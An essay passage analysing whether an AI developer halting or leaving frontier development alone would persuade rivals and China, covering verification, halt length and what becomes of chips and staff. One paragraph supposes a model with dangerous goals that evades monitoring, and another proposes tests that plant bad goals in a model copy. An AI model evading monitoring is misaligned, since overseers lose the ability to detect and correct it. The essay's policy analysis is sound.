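The Soviet Union could tell that the United States was still testing nuclear weapons because explosions shake the ground. Training runs don't, and Anthropic's June essay points out that they are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. A developer that paused might therefore not know whether its rivals had paused too.

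AI researchers can change employers in a few weeks, whereas Soviet weapons scientists couldn't move to an American laboratory when their own stopped testing. In the fictional story, several Anthropic employees soon interview at OpenAI. Kwa expected Anthropic's safety research to collapse because the company couldn't afford computing power.

The comparison with the superpowers is too pessimistic in one respect, because Congress could order every American developer to stop, whereas no government could do that to both superpowers. A company that stops alone may therefore succeed by persuading lawmakers, even if it persuades none of its rivals.

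### What would China conclude?

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause alone, which is different from Anthropic pausing alone. Lifland wrote that the country should pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Under his plan, the country would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

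If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese officials would see OpenAI and Google still training models and working with the American military. They would learn something about Anthropic but little about the United States. They would learn far more from a national pause, because the government would be holding back companies that wanted to continue.

The Fudan researchers' reaction to Anthropic's June essay suggests how much suspicion a pause by Anthropic alone would face. They linked the essay to the company's plan to sell shares and noted that it released two new models five days later. They also cited a report that Anthropic engineers were helping the National Security Agency (NSA) plan offensive cyber operations. In their view, no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily, and a pause initiative that relies on companies alone could become a rhetorical tool in the competition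 between states. The researchers speak for one university's research office, not the Chinese government, and they were judging an essay rather than an actual halt. A halt would answer their complaint about the new models but not the one about the NSA.

Kwa, commenting on the fictional story, thought that China mostly doesn't believe AI could cause human extinction and mainly wants to be free of American export controls on chips. The story's author replied that hardly anyone seemed to be asking the Chinese. If Kwa is right, a pause combined with tighter export controls could look to China like an attempt to keep it behind while America paused. Amodei's September plan pairs talks with export controls, and so does the AI Futures Project's fallback if talks fail, which includes slowing China down. American officials may think these measures are compatible, but they would have to persuade the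 Chinese, who have good reason to doubt it.

### Making a stop easier to read

A developer could stop in a way that makes others less likely to draw the wrong conclusions. In the same comment, Kwa sketched what he considered a more competent version of the story's pause. In his version, Anthropic's best model has dangerous goals and can evade monitoring, and the company spends weeks trying every fix it can think of. It learns privately that other laboratories are seeing similar problems. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute review the evidence, and Anthropic presents it to its rivals before Amodei asks Congress to make every company pause. By then, people would have less reason to think that Anthropic had merely lost its nerve or built one bad model.

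The length of the halt also matters. If a developer announces a three-month halt, its rivals know what they would give up by matching it. But the three months may end before the developer has solved the problem, and if it restarts anyway, people will conclude that the danger was never serious. The developer would prevent this by promising not to restart until a stated test is passed. For example, an outside institute might have to show that it can reliably find bad goals deliberately planted in a copy of the model. But nobody may ever pass the test, so investors would want to know what happens in that case.

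Inspectors could confirm that training had stopped and that the company had met its own test before restarting. These checks would matter even more in a complete halt than in Anthropic's present delay, because the pressure to restart would grow every week.

A developer that explicitly invites rivals to stop too could set a deadline for them to join. If none did, it could restart without breaking its word, as the Soviet Union did in 1987. But rivals that preferred to race could wait for the deadline to pass. A deadline also makes sense for a developer that wants time for safety research, but not for one that says its next model would probably escape human control, because it would be saying that it will build the model anyway if its rivals refuse.

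### Leaving for good

A permanent exit would avoid the embarrassment of a restart and be harder to dismiss as a maneuver, since the company could never profit from it. But it would leave the company with nothing left to bargain with. A developer that has paused can still promise to stay paused if others join it and threaten to resume if they don't. It can also use its existing models to study how to make AI safe.

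What happened to the company's staff and chips would matter even more. If one of five developers with equal computing power pauses and keeps its chips but doesn't use them for capabilities research, the computing power available for building more capable models falls by a fifth. If the company instead closes and the other four split its chips evenly, the total stays the same and each of them has a quarter more than before. They could also hire its engineers, who would bring much of what they had learned.

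If Anthropic left AI development, it couldn't keep its rented chips idle, and Google could train its own models on the ones it owns. An exit meant to slow AI down would need a plan for the chips, the model weights and the people. Without one, Anthropic's enormous sacrifice would mostly benefit its competitors.
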